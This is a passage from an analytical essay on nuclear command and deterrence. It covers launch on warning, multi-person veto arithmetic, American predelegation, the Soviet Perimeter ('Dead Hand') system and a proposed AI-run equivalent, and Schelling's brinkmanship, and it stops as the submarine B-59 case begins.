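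The deadline exists because missiles in fixed silos may not survive if a country rides out an attack and responds only once it is certain. The alternative is launch on warning, which Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, defines as firing in response to sensor data, before any incoming warhead has exploded. When senators asked in 1983 about putting the new MX missile in existing silos, General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that "the Soviets have no assurance that we will ride out the attack". The possibility of a hasty launch was supposed to deter by itself. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) still defend this idea in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required. They argue that Russia would be less likely to risk a disarming strike if it knew the president had only minutes to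 consider an answer.

Chambers and colleagues also dispute that the president would have little real choice but to launch. They say that American policy across several administrations has been not to rely on launch on warning. Because submarines at sea would survive, they argue, the pressure to fire the silo missiles would be high only in a massive attack on them, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that in every past false alarm, staff recognized the error before the president had to decide. Blair and the study may both be right, because Blair describes how exercises run and the study describes what policy permits. A rival will care which account better predicts what a frightened president would do, but neither can draw on a real case.

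The closest cases are false alarms that never reached the president. At 1:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Officers sent bomber crews to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. A failed computer chip had put random digits in the part of a routine test message that gave the number of missiles detected. Borning thought the United States had not been close to launching, since people had time to notice that the computers were wrong. He doubted that officers would dismiss a warning so quickly during a crisis.

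A rival can shorten the time a government has to decide by moving its missiles closer. In the early 1980s NATO deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. Soviet statements in response included threats to adopt launch on warning, though the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in 1983 that Moscow was doing so. Once the warning time is shorter than a person needs to decide, a government that wants to retaliate has to make the decision earlier, which can mean giving authority to subordinates or to a machine.

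The physicist Richard Garwin proposed something close to the last of these in case American submarines ever became vulnerable. As Borning describes the plan, sensors would detect a massive attack, leaders would only confirm that it was under way, and about 50 missiles would launch unarmed. They would arm in flight if they received an encrypted command. Garwin also discussed launching them armed, with a command to disarm, which would make the veto fail-deadly instead of fail-safe. Either way, leaders could use their veto after launch, when they would have a little more information. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching and might launch its own. Today, nobody can disarm or recall American missiles after launch.

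Schelling preferred to remove the need for haste. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well but leaves an awful choice whenever a warning comes in, and that the person in charge may be "too indecisive, or too wise" to match a computer's speed. Missiles that can survive an attack let their owner wait. A rival who knows this has less reason to fear a panicky launch and can wait too. A veto then reduces credibility less, because the person holding it can take a day to confirm the attack and still have missiles to retaliate with.

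American submarine and missile crews already have different instructions for unexpected launch orders. In the 1990s, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could have taken over a transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Blair reports that the Navy then changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not give its Minuteman crews the same instruction, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed. Submarines that survive an attack still need surviving leaders to command them, so Ford's *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders* gives priority to sturdier command links.

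Software might also save some time. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Northrop Grumman project that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, which could let operators rule out false tracks sooner. The gain would be smaller if officials in a hurry accepted the software's answer without checking it, a habit known as automation bias.

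### Several people who must agree

If n people must each approve a strike, and each approves independently with probability p, the strike goes ahead with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.9, the probability is 0.81 with two people and 0.729 with three. According to Arceneaux, Russia's procedure for authorizing nuclear use involves three people: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

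Extra veto holders also catch more mistakes, so their effect on a threat depends on how many mistakes are left to catch. The error-prone system from the previous section ordered a strike 90 percent of the time after a provocation and 30 percent of the time without one. Suppose each person reviewing its orders approves 90 percent of those that follow a provocation and 10 percent of those that don't, independently of the other reviewers.

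| People who must agree | Strike after a provocation | Strike without one | Conditionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.003 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.0003 | 0.656 |

The first veto holder blocks nearly all undeserved strikes. A second can lower the probability of an undeserved strike by at most the remaining 0.03, and lowers the probability of a deserved one by 0.081. The defender might still want the second, because a mistaken strike becomes a tenth as likely and the threat still works. With a third, conditionality falls below the 0.7 that this system needed to deter its rival.

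In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. One proposal that Blair discusses would require the defense secretary to confirm that an order to use nuclear weapons first came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Retaliation would need no extra approval. The requirement would therefore mainly weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons first on behalf of an ally, which is already among the hardest threats to believe.

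Lower down the chain of command, the two-person rule prevents any individual from launching alone. Both officers in a Minuteman crew must turn their keys at the same moment. If each had a 10 percent chance of refusing, a crew would turn its keys only 81 percent of the time, which would be a serious weakness if every crew had to take part. But only two of the five crews in a squadron need to vote for launch, as Knight-Boyle explains, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in the other three crews refused. With the same 10 percent chance of refusal, at least two crews would vote for launch about 99.4 percent of the time. The vote among crews therefore keeps an authorized launch reliable despite the two-person rule. A submarine launch reportedly needs four particular officers, and if each had the same chance of refusing, the submarine would fire only about 66 percent of the time.

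All of these figures assume that each person decides separately, which is doubtful for officers who have had the same training and are looking at the same data. Suppose that three veto holders decide exactly as one person would four times in five, and independently the rest of the time. A genuine order then gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.87, close to the 0.9 for a single person. But they also let through about eighty mistaken orders in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand for three independent people. In the error-prone system, conditionality is 0.755. The threat is more believable than with three independent people, but the defender loses most of the protection it wanted from the second and third.

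Some mistakes are almost perfectly correlated across veto holders. Launch crews compare the codes in their orders with codes from a safe, and if the codes match, Blair writes, they assume that the order came from the president. This is a good check against an impostor, but it does not test whether an attack is under way, so adding crews will not help if a false alarm has convinced the president.

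In the warning system, independence is instead meant to come from the sensors, because the system compares data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles. Borning thought simultaneous false alerts from both were very unlikely in normal conditions. He was less sure about complex systems as a whole, where designers may not have foreseen every way parts can fail together and backup equipment adds complexity. Lecture notes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) similarly warn that too many redundant sensors can produce conflicting data and a common point of failure.

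Borning was uneasy in 1987 about "data fusion", the use of computers to merge many sources into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit now plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence on possible threats, according to Agahi. Combining sources may well make the picture more accurate, but if every veto holder works from it, a second or third person will seldom catch an error the first missed. In June 1980 the officers became suspicious partly because their screens showed different things. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which collected the sensor data, saw no attack, because the failed chip was in the machine that passed its results to everyone else.

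## Nuclear command: predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1950s the always/never problem forced the American government to decide who would respond if a Soviet attack killed the president. President Eisenhower authorized a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union began working seriously on the same problem about twenty years later. Its leaders would not delegate launch authority, which Blair attributes to a political culture of central control, so its engineers built a system to send the launch order after a strike had killed the leadership.

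### Permission in advance

In late 1956 Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In late 1959 he approved predelegation instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the Atlantic and European commands. This chronology comes from the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), a set of documents the government had kept secret for almost forty years.

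Early drafts covered two situations. In one, an attack by sea or air left no time to consult the president. In the other, enemy attacks prevented the president from deciding, and a commander had to protect forces abroad or retaliate for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that the commander knew such an attack had in fact occurred. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains part of the order to the Strategic Air Command, which applied if approved procedures had authenticated a nuclear attack on the United States and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

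These instructions made a launch easier if an attack was authenticated and the president was silent, which is a mild form of fail-deadly rule. A general still had to judge that these conditions held and then choose to fire.

John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force anyway. According to Blair, he neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones because he was nervous about overruling a revered general. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, was sure he could send the launch order if the lines to Kennedy went down. His forces had many communications problems during the crisis.

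Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, concluded soon afterwards that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Nevertheless, in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that until October 1968 they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country had launched it. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing these orders, which Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called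 "dangerous." Under the new instructions, commanders could choose a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer conventional attacks with conventional weapons.

The old orders also deterred poorly by Myerson's measure. If a Soviet strike had killed Johnson in 1967, China would have suffered the same punishment whether or not it had joined the attack, so in that event the threat gave China no reason to stay out. Even a conventional Soviet attack that killed the president would have triggered the full nuclear response, so if Moscow had known the orders, it would have had little reason to hold back its own nuclear weapons.

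As far as the record shows, Washington never told either country. Even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in American command could not discuss the instructions, so any deterrent effect depended on Soviet guesses. Some Soviet officers did guess that the Americans had some kind of backup. In a 1992 interview, the Soviet general Varfolomei Korobushin described American flying command posts that used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He may have heard a garbled version of the real backup, a few rockets fitted with radio transmitters to broadcast the launch order. Launch officers recorded that order, and Blair says the Air Force picked officers with sonorous voices.

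Blair's research suggests that predelegation lasted at least into the mid-1980s. It is not publicly known whether it still exists or whether plans for passing power down the line of succession have replaced it.

### Perimeter, step by step

Andrian Danilevich, a general who wrote much of the Soviet General Staff's secret work on strategy, recalled that planners first tried to prevent unauthorized launches, then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee that the missiles would launch. Perimeter, which some of the people involved called Dead Hand, was part of their solution.

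Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. Together with later accounts, his description gives five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which lower commands do not normally have. Until it arrives, the station cannot launch anything.
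2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions. The people involved variously listed light, radiation, seismic shock and a jump in air pressure as the signals.
3. Other equipment checks whether the station can still communicate with the General Staff. While the link works, the General Staff can give or withhold the order itself.
4. If the sensors register explosions and the link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. The usual description has three officers in a concrete sphere deep underground.
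5. The station sends the launch order through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away, where command rockets take off. They fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes and transmit the signal to fire, and the nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter without recognizing it, since the two Soviet missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, looked like routine trials. The first, a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, relayed an order from space to an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, which left its silo in Kazakhstan and flew to Kamchatka. The test is good evidence for the fifth step. It is also some evidence for the first, since the General Staff began the exercise by sending the activating message from a mock war room in Leningrad. It provides little evidence about the sensors,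 because a peacetime test involved no real explosions near Moscow for them to detect.

The fourth step matters most for the veto, and Blair described it differently in 1993. He wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. Such a team may hold a nominal veto because its members could refuse to work, but nobody has asked them to judge whether to launch. In Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the people in the bunker do make that decision. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who knew the system well.

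### Whether the trigger was automatic

In the early 1990s John Hines interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) publishes the transcripts and leaves open whether Perimeter's automatic trigger ever became fully operational. The witnesses disagree, and one seems to contradict himself.

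Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, gave the most definite account. In December 1992 he said that a system was already in place that would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the command centers and killed all the leaders. "Thus, there was no need for anyone to push a button," according to Hines and Mishulovich's notes in *Summary of Interview*. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would come on only in a crisis.

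Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said nine months later that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger. His institute's director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry both approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, turned it down. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". He told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that Korobushin, an adviser, had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

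In the National Security Archive's *Series of five interviews*, Danilevich first described a missile that would signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons, though only after seismic activity had shown that a massive strike had landed. But a few minutes later he said that automatic retaliation was a dangerous idea that could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the General Staff had rejected it.

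Most of this fits together if the command rockets and the trigger are treated as separate. Burr and Savranskaya distinguish a system in which a person launches the command rockets from one in which sensors do. A contributor to the online discussion *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) goes further and calls Perimeter "just a communication system" that uses rockets in case other lines fail. On this reading, the Soviet Union built the rockets but dropped the fully automatic trigger. The sensors may have kept a smaller role, as a condition for giving the duty officers authority. This reading would also explain why the November 1984 test took place only two months after Akhromeev took office.

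Korobushin's account is the hardest to reconcile with a semi-automatic system, and he was in a position to know. He may have meant only that no *leader* would have to push a button. He also had a reason to leave out the three officers who might refuse, because he brought the system up to show that an American directive of 1980, which analysts connected with early strikes on the Soviet leadership, "would have been futile". But several other interviewees also said that the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger for use in crises, so the semi-automatic version is only the most likely one. All of this evidence comes from the memories of a few people, most of whom spoke years after the decisions.

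### Buying time for the leaders

Like the film's doomsday device, Perimeter was a secret, so it could not deter an attacker. In Thompson's article, Yarynich explains the secrecy by describing the system as a "self-deterrent" that would restrain the Soviet leadership. It would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military", because leaders would no longer have to choose within minutes between firing on a doubtful warning and perhaps never being able to fire.

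A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. A leader sees a warning that is genuine with probability q. Firing on a false alarm starts a war, which the leader counts as a loss of 100. Waiting through a real attack means losing the chance to retaliate, which the leader also counts as a loss of 100. Firing then looks better whenever q is above 50 percent. If a system like Perimeter gives an 80 percent chance of retaliation even after the leader has died, the expected loss from waiting through a real attack falls to 20, and the threshold for firing rises to about 83 percent. If the system would work only half the time, the threshold is about 67 percent.

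This benefit does not require the rival to know about the system, since only the Soviet leaders have to believe in it. Switching it on by mistake also does far less harm than launching by mistake. Danilevich mentions flocks of geese as a real source of false warnings, and in such a case the General Staff can presumably switch the system off again.

There is some reason to doubt that Perimeter did much to relieve the pressure to launch quickly. Korobushin told Hines that the missile forces planned to launch while American warheads were still in flight. Soviet satellites could detect an attack about thirty minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about fourteen minutes before. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, which left the leaders more than ten minutes to decide. Korobushin asked why else the country would have spent billions of rubles on such a fast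 control system. So even if Perimeter was supposed to make haste unnecessary, the Soviet Union also paid for the ability to launch quickly. The two systems are compatible because they could insure against different failures, but a leader trained to fire within ten minutes might well have done so even with Perimeter switched on.

There is better evidence that leaders found the decision unbearable. Danilevich attended a 1972 exercise at which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Brezhnev then had to push a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister, "are you sure this is just an exercise?" A rival who knew this might have wondered whether Brezhnev would order a nuclear strike.

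### The officers in the bunker

If the semi-automatic account is right, Perimeter kept a human veto but moved it down the chain of command. It also removed several other vetoes. American Minuteman crews vote on a launch, but the Soviet command rockets would have bypassed the field crews, leaving the few people in the bunker as the last who could stop a launch.

The officers would probably have had more time than a president reacting to a warning, since the attack would already have landed and Korobushin said that specially hardened silos protected the command rockets. But they would have had much less information. Sealed underground with a dead telephone line, they would have had little beyond the sensor readings, and could not have asked how large the attack was, who had carried it out, or whether somebody was already negotiating a ceasefire.

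Usually this would not matter, because a real war is by far the most likely reason for both nuclear explosions near Moscow and a loss of contact with the General Staff. But it would matter for the kind of mistake that worried McNamara. A single accidental explosion close to the capital might trip the sensors and cut the cables at once, so requiring both conditions gives less protection than it seems to, and three officers reading the same instruments would not add much.

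No one knows how willing the crew would have been to launch. According to Thompson, even Yarynich could not say whether he would have pushed the button. But deterrence may not have required much willingness. If the General Staff switches the system on in nine crises out of ten and the equipment works nine times out of ten, the chance of retaliation is 81 percent with a fully obedient crew and about 40 percent with a crew that refuses half the time. The challenger in the retaliation game is deterred by a 9 percent chance, so it would not attack even if the crew refused more than eight times out of ten. When the harm from retaliation far exceeds any gain from attacking, as with a nuclear attack on a superpower's capital, a human veto reduces the threat's credibility very little.

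The officers would also have less to lose than a president deciding whether to avenge an ally. By the time they get a choice, the country has probably already lost most of what holding back might save. Moving the veto to them therefore makes the threat more believable than leaving it with Brezhnev, even setting aside the chance that he would be dead.

Perimeter's main weakness as a deterrent is that someone must first switch it on. If it is off when a surprise attack begins, it can respond only if the General Staff activates it before the warheads land, and Pershing II missiles launched from Europe would have left only a few minutes to do so. The safeguard of keeping it off in normal times also depends on what officials consider normal. Vitalii Kataev, a former party official who sat in on Korobushin's interview, said that his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period"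 and had kept someone on duty every night. If the same people had decided when to switch Perimeter on, it could have stayed on for years.

### Did Moscow tie its hands?

Schelling wrote that a threat is most credible when it leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", and many later writers took Perimeter to be a government following this advice. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, rejects that reading as part of his argument that no state has let a computer start a war. More broadly, he argues that states occasionally tie their own hands, but only in narrow circumstances and no more tightly than they think necessary.

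The semi-automatic Perimeter system was off in peacetime, left the decision with the General Staff as long as anyone there could be reached, and probably needed human consent at the last step. It also had a different purpose from Schelling's burned bridge. An army burns its bridge because it fears it would choose to retreat, whereas Soviet planners mostly feared that their leaders would be unable to give an order they wanted to give. A machine that solves this problem need not take any choice away from a living leader.

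Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, political scientists who study automated nuclear threats, draw the opposite lesson from Perimeter, which they take as evidence that states have a real incentive to automate. Surikov's story supports them more than one would expect from Reiter's thesis. Engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, and the head of their institute and a senior party official approved it. Then one marshal rejected it on the advice of one general. Reiter could fairly answer that the rejection is just the aversion he describes, and that it came from the officers who would have had to live with the machine. Still, a different marshal might have accepted it, which makes it hard to be confident about a rule whose most important case was this close.

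Soviet engineers were less cautious about automating warning than about automating launch. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the satellite warning system originally had a visual channel, through which an operator would help evaluate a possible attack. The designers later removed it, arguing that highly qualified professionals had written and checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotions. The warning then went out automatically, though an operator could still argue over a separate channel that it was a mistake, as a duty officer did during a false alarm in 1983. Reiter's claim about who can start a war can be true even if machines control most of what the decision-maker sees.

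### An American version

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks) that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time between detection and impact to make a decision. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses the government had chosen beforehand, that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces.

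This would go further than what the Soviet Union seems to have built. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to confuse with anything else. A system designed to launch before incoming warheads landed would have to act on sensor warnings, so false alarms could trigger it. In terms of the conditionality formula, it would raise the chance of a strike after a provocation, but also the chance of a strike without one.

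Luke O'Brien replied on the same site, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the United States should not build a dead hand. That September, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly advocated military AI, publicly rejected the idea too. He named nuclear command and control as the one area where he would hold back from using AI. The Senate committee's 2026 defense bill would put a similar limit into law.

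Danilevich probably gave the best argument against the proposal in 1992, when he explained why Moscow no longer needed automatic retaliation. A country can keep a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy practically cannot destroy, with several separate command centers able to reach them. Soviet planners thought a tenth of their original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. The United States already has such a reserve in its submarines. The proposal makes more sense if the main vulnerability is the leadership and its links to the submarines, but sturdier links and a longer list of successors would address that problem with less risk.

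### Perimeter today

Russia says it still has the Perimeter system. Ryabikhin reports that, according to the defense ministry's website, the system was introduced in 1986, and that General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was on combat duty. Officials have published almost nothing about how it works. According to unconfirmed reports, its central component now runs on artificial intelligence software.

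Perimeter's official purpose is to back up Kazbek, the normal system for sending nuclear orders. Each of the three officials who authorize Russian nuclear use has a Kazbek briefcase, and a launch needs codes from at least two of them. If each would independently agree nine times out of ten, at least two would agree about 97 percent of the time, so a single reluctant official hardly weakens the threat. But an attack that killed any two of them would disable Kazbek, and Perimeter covers that case.

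The most prominent recent threat involving Perimeter came in the summer of 2025. After President Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, criticized the ultimatum. Trump called him a failed former president and told him to watch his words. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous "the non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand' can be", in the translation given by TheBlaze's *Unintended consequences Trump dispatches nuclear subs following radioactive engagement*. On August 1 Trump announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025).

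Medvedev's remark was poorly suited to its purpose as a threat, because Perimeter would answer a nuclear attack on Russia and Trump's ultimatum was about Ukraine. An automatic response to nuclear explosions near Moscow does not make Russia more likely to fire because of an ultimatum. Medvedev also had no evident power to switch the system on. The remark drew a reaction, which Perimeter could not have done while it was secret, but the reaction was a countermove. *What Trump's Submarine Threat and Russia's INF Exit Really Mean*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the exchange as nuclear signaling that had moved to social media. According to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025), the Kremlin's spokesman then called for caution and said that President Putin determines foreign policy and that his position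 is definitive.

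## Threats that leave something to chance

Medvedev could not credibly threaten to fire nuclear missiles over an ultimatum about Ukraine. If his remark worried anyone, it was probably because a quarrel between nuclear powers can escalate into war even when neither government wants one. Schelling's second answer to the credibility problem relies on this risk. A state that would never choose a ruinous war can still take a step that makes one somewhat more likely, and its rival then has to decide whether the dispute is worth the risk.

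Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, quotes his explanation that "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Brinkmanship means deliberately making such threats by raising a shared risk until one side backs down.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would drag them both down. But one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where loose stones or a gust of wind could make them both fall. If neither climber could fall by accident, moving closer to the edge would not be a threat. A state with perfect control over its forces could not make this kind of threat either, and a human veto is one way for a state to get more control.

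### A die on the chessboard

Schelling also added an outcome to chess called disaster, which is worse for both players than an ordinary defeat. In the first version, disaster follows automatically if one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the center line. Whoever crosses first has the advantage, because the opponent can then cross only by causing disaster.

In the second version, the referee rolls a die when both pieces are across. A one means disaster; otherwise play continues. If both pieces are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again. A player can now follow the opponent across, because the move creates a one-in-six chance of disaster instead of making it certain. Neither player has the last clear chance any more, since either can end the danger by pulling back and neither knows which roll will bring disaster.

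The chance of disaster within n rolls is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. The last two columns of the table add to Schelling's game a person who can notice an ace and stop it before it takes effect.

| Rolls | No veto | Person catches half the aces | Person catches nine in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 23.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 59.8% | 35.3% | 8.1% |

Whether these risks are worth running depends on the stakes. In the retaliation game, the challenger gained 10 by taking an ally's territory, the defender lost 10, and each side lost 100 if they went to war. Suppose the challenger has just taken the territory and the defender sends warships into the waters around it. Each day that both fleets stay there counts as one roll.

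With the ordinary die, the defender would lose an average of 16.7 in a single day, more than the 10 it wants to recover, so it would not send the ships, and the challenger can work that out. If somebody catches half of the accidents, the average loss falls to 8.3, which the defender would accept if it expected the challenger to leave afterwards. A partial veto can therefore make this kind of threat *more* credible by making the risk small enough for a sensible government to take.

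Each fleet is then waiting for the other to give up. If the challenger stays another day, it loses 8.3 on average, and it keeps its 10 only if the day passes safely and the defender then gives up. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if the challenger is more than 91 percent sure that the defender will give up. The same calculation gives the defender a threshold of 82 percent. Both could be that confident, although at least one of them would be wrong.

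The risk a government ran yesterday doesn't affect today's decision, so each government faces the same choice every morning. Two governments that would have refused a risk of about 34 percent at the start can reach it in five days by accepting 8 percent each day. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) likewise models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both sides engaging in brinkmanship.

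The danger in Schelling's game is also conditional, in Myerson's sense, because it stops when a player retreats. A missile system that might go off by accident would remain dangerous whatever the rival did.

### When the veto works too well

If the person catches nine accidents in ten, the total risk after five days is 8.1 percent. The challenger in the retaliation game would accept up to 9.1 percent, so it could plan to stay all five days and wait for the defender to give up. If the person caught every accident, no shared risk would remain, and the defender could only threaten a deliberate war, a threat the challenger already did not believe.

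*AI Arms and Influence* describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Jaguar Land Rover designed a concept self-driving car with cartoon-like eyes that turn toward people about to cross the road. Payne argues that if pedestrians could be sure the car would always stop, they would step out whenever they liked. The eyes make them a little less sure, even though the car will in fact stop. A state whose veto holders are known to be very reliable has the same problem, because its rivals can act as they like, confident that it will hold back.

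If a person catches nine accidents in ten, the state could restore the original danger by doing things that cause ten times as many. But it would then lose all the safety that the person had provided.

The effect also depends on who holds the veto. If the president can personally stop every accident, the rival only has to guess what the president wants, and it already believes that the president does not want a war. A lieutenant on a ship that is out of radio contact for hours is harder to predict. Neither the president nor the rival can count on the lieutenant to stop an accident, so some of the threat survives, but the president also can't end the danger after getting what he wanted.

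### Machines, subordinates and leaders

The political scientists Pauly and McDermott distinguish three sources of chance in a nuclear crisis: accidents, people whom a leader does not control, and the leader's own lack of self-control. A veto affects each source differently.

Accidents include mechanical failures and collisions. Leaders can make them more likely by putting forces on alert or moving them closer to the enemy, and Schelling thought one aircraft buzzing another was the purest real example of his idea. Routine can also add unintended danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures. A person who catches errors reduces this risk, as in the table.

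At nearly the same time, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. The chance came from human judgment, so giving the officers a veto over their equipment would not have removed it, but a lock that only Moscow could open might have. Pauly and McDermott accordingly expect forces with delegated launch authority to suit brinkmanship better than forces under tight central control. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, emphasizes how many layers of both militaries could affect events that October.

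A leader may also panic, lash out after a humiliation or misread the other side. A veto held only by that leader does not protect against this danger. Someone else would have to be able to refuse, as in proposals to require a second official's agreement before an American president could use nuclear weapons first.

Automation can move a danger from one category to another. Pauly and McDermott classify false alarms as problems of self-control, because a machine produces the warning but a person acts on it. If a machine launched on the warning, the same false alarm would be a pure accident, and nobody would have a chance to recognize that it was false.

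### Someone still has to launch

Pauly and McDermott's main objection to Schelling is that chance alone cannot start a nuclear war. Unless a state has built a doomsday machine, someone has to decide to launch, even after a collision or the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon. They redraw Schelling's slope as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, possibly hurt, and can still choose to climb back up or go further down. Since jumping into the abyss is as irrational from a lower ledge as from the top, accidents only postpone the credibility problem.

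American policymakers held off on retaliating after the Soviets shot down the U-2. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites their restraint as evidence that leaders can step back even after a serious provocation. The shootdown was the kind of uncontrolled event that Schelling had in mind, and American leaders still decided how to respond.

In 1985, the political scientist Robert Powell made the related argument that limited options stay limited if leaders are rational and remain in control of escalation. A threat that leaves something to chance then depends on someone acting irrationally at the last step, and if that is implausible, the threat leaves nothing to chance.

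Pauly and McDermott argue that a rival can plausibly fear an American president's decision even though the president keeps full authority over the weapons. People who are frightened, exhausted or angry do not reliably choose what a calm person would, and each leader knows this about the other. Pauly and McDermott mention General Hideki Tojo, who in 1941 compared some of the choices a leader faces to leaping from a temple veranda with his eyes shut. Leaders also tend to see the other side as more unified than it is, so they may respond to a local officer's mistake as if it were a deliberate order.

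A veto holder might therefore let a ruinous retaliation go ahead out of confusion or panic as well as revenge, and even a one-in-ten chance of that would deter the challenger in the retaliation game.

Pauly and McDermott support their theory with illustrative cases, but it is hard to show that a government gave way *because* it feared its opponent's temper. Reiter argues that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried to look mad and that none of them gained anything by it. His evidence weakens Pauly and McDermott's theory less than it may seem to, because their mechanism requires only ordinary emotions under stress, which a leader does not have to fake. It does suggest that leaders have trouble using their own unpredictability deliberately, though they may still frighten a rival without meaning to.

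The same emotions affect the person whose job is to stop accidents. An officer who catches half of them on a quiet day may catch fewer after a week without sleep, and one who is convinced that war has started may stop none. The table's fixed percentages leave this out. In a real crisis, the chance of disaster on each roll would probably rise over time, because more would go wrong and the people checking for mistakes would get worse at catching them.

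### Submarine B-59

The best-known case in which a person may have prevented a nuclear launch of this kind took place on a Soviet submarine near Cuba. On October 1, 1962, four diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula, each carrying one nuclear torpedo with a yield of about 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The boats were unsuited to warm water, and a sailor's diary from the mission describes broken equipment, a lack of fresh air and men losing more than a third of their weight.

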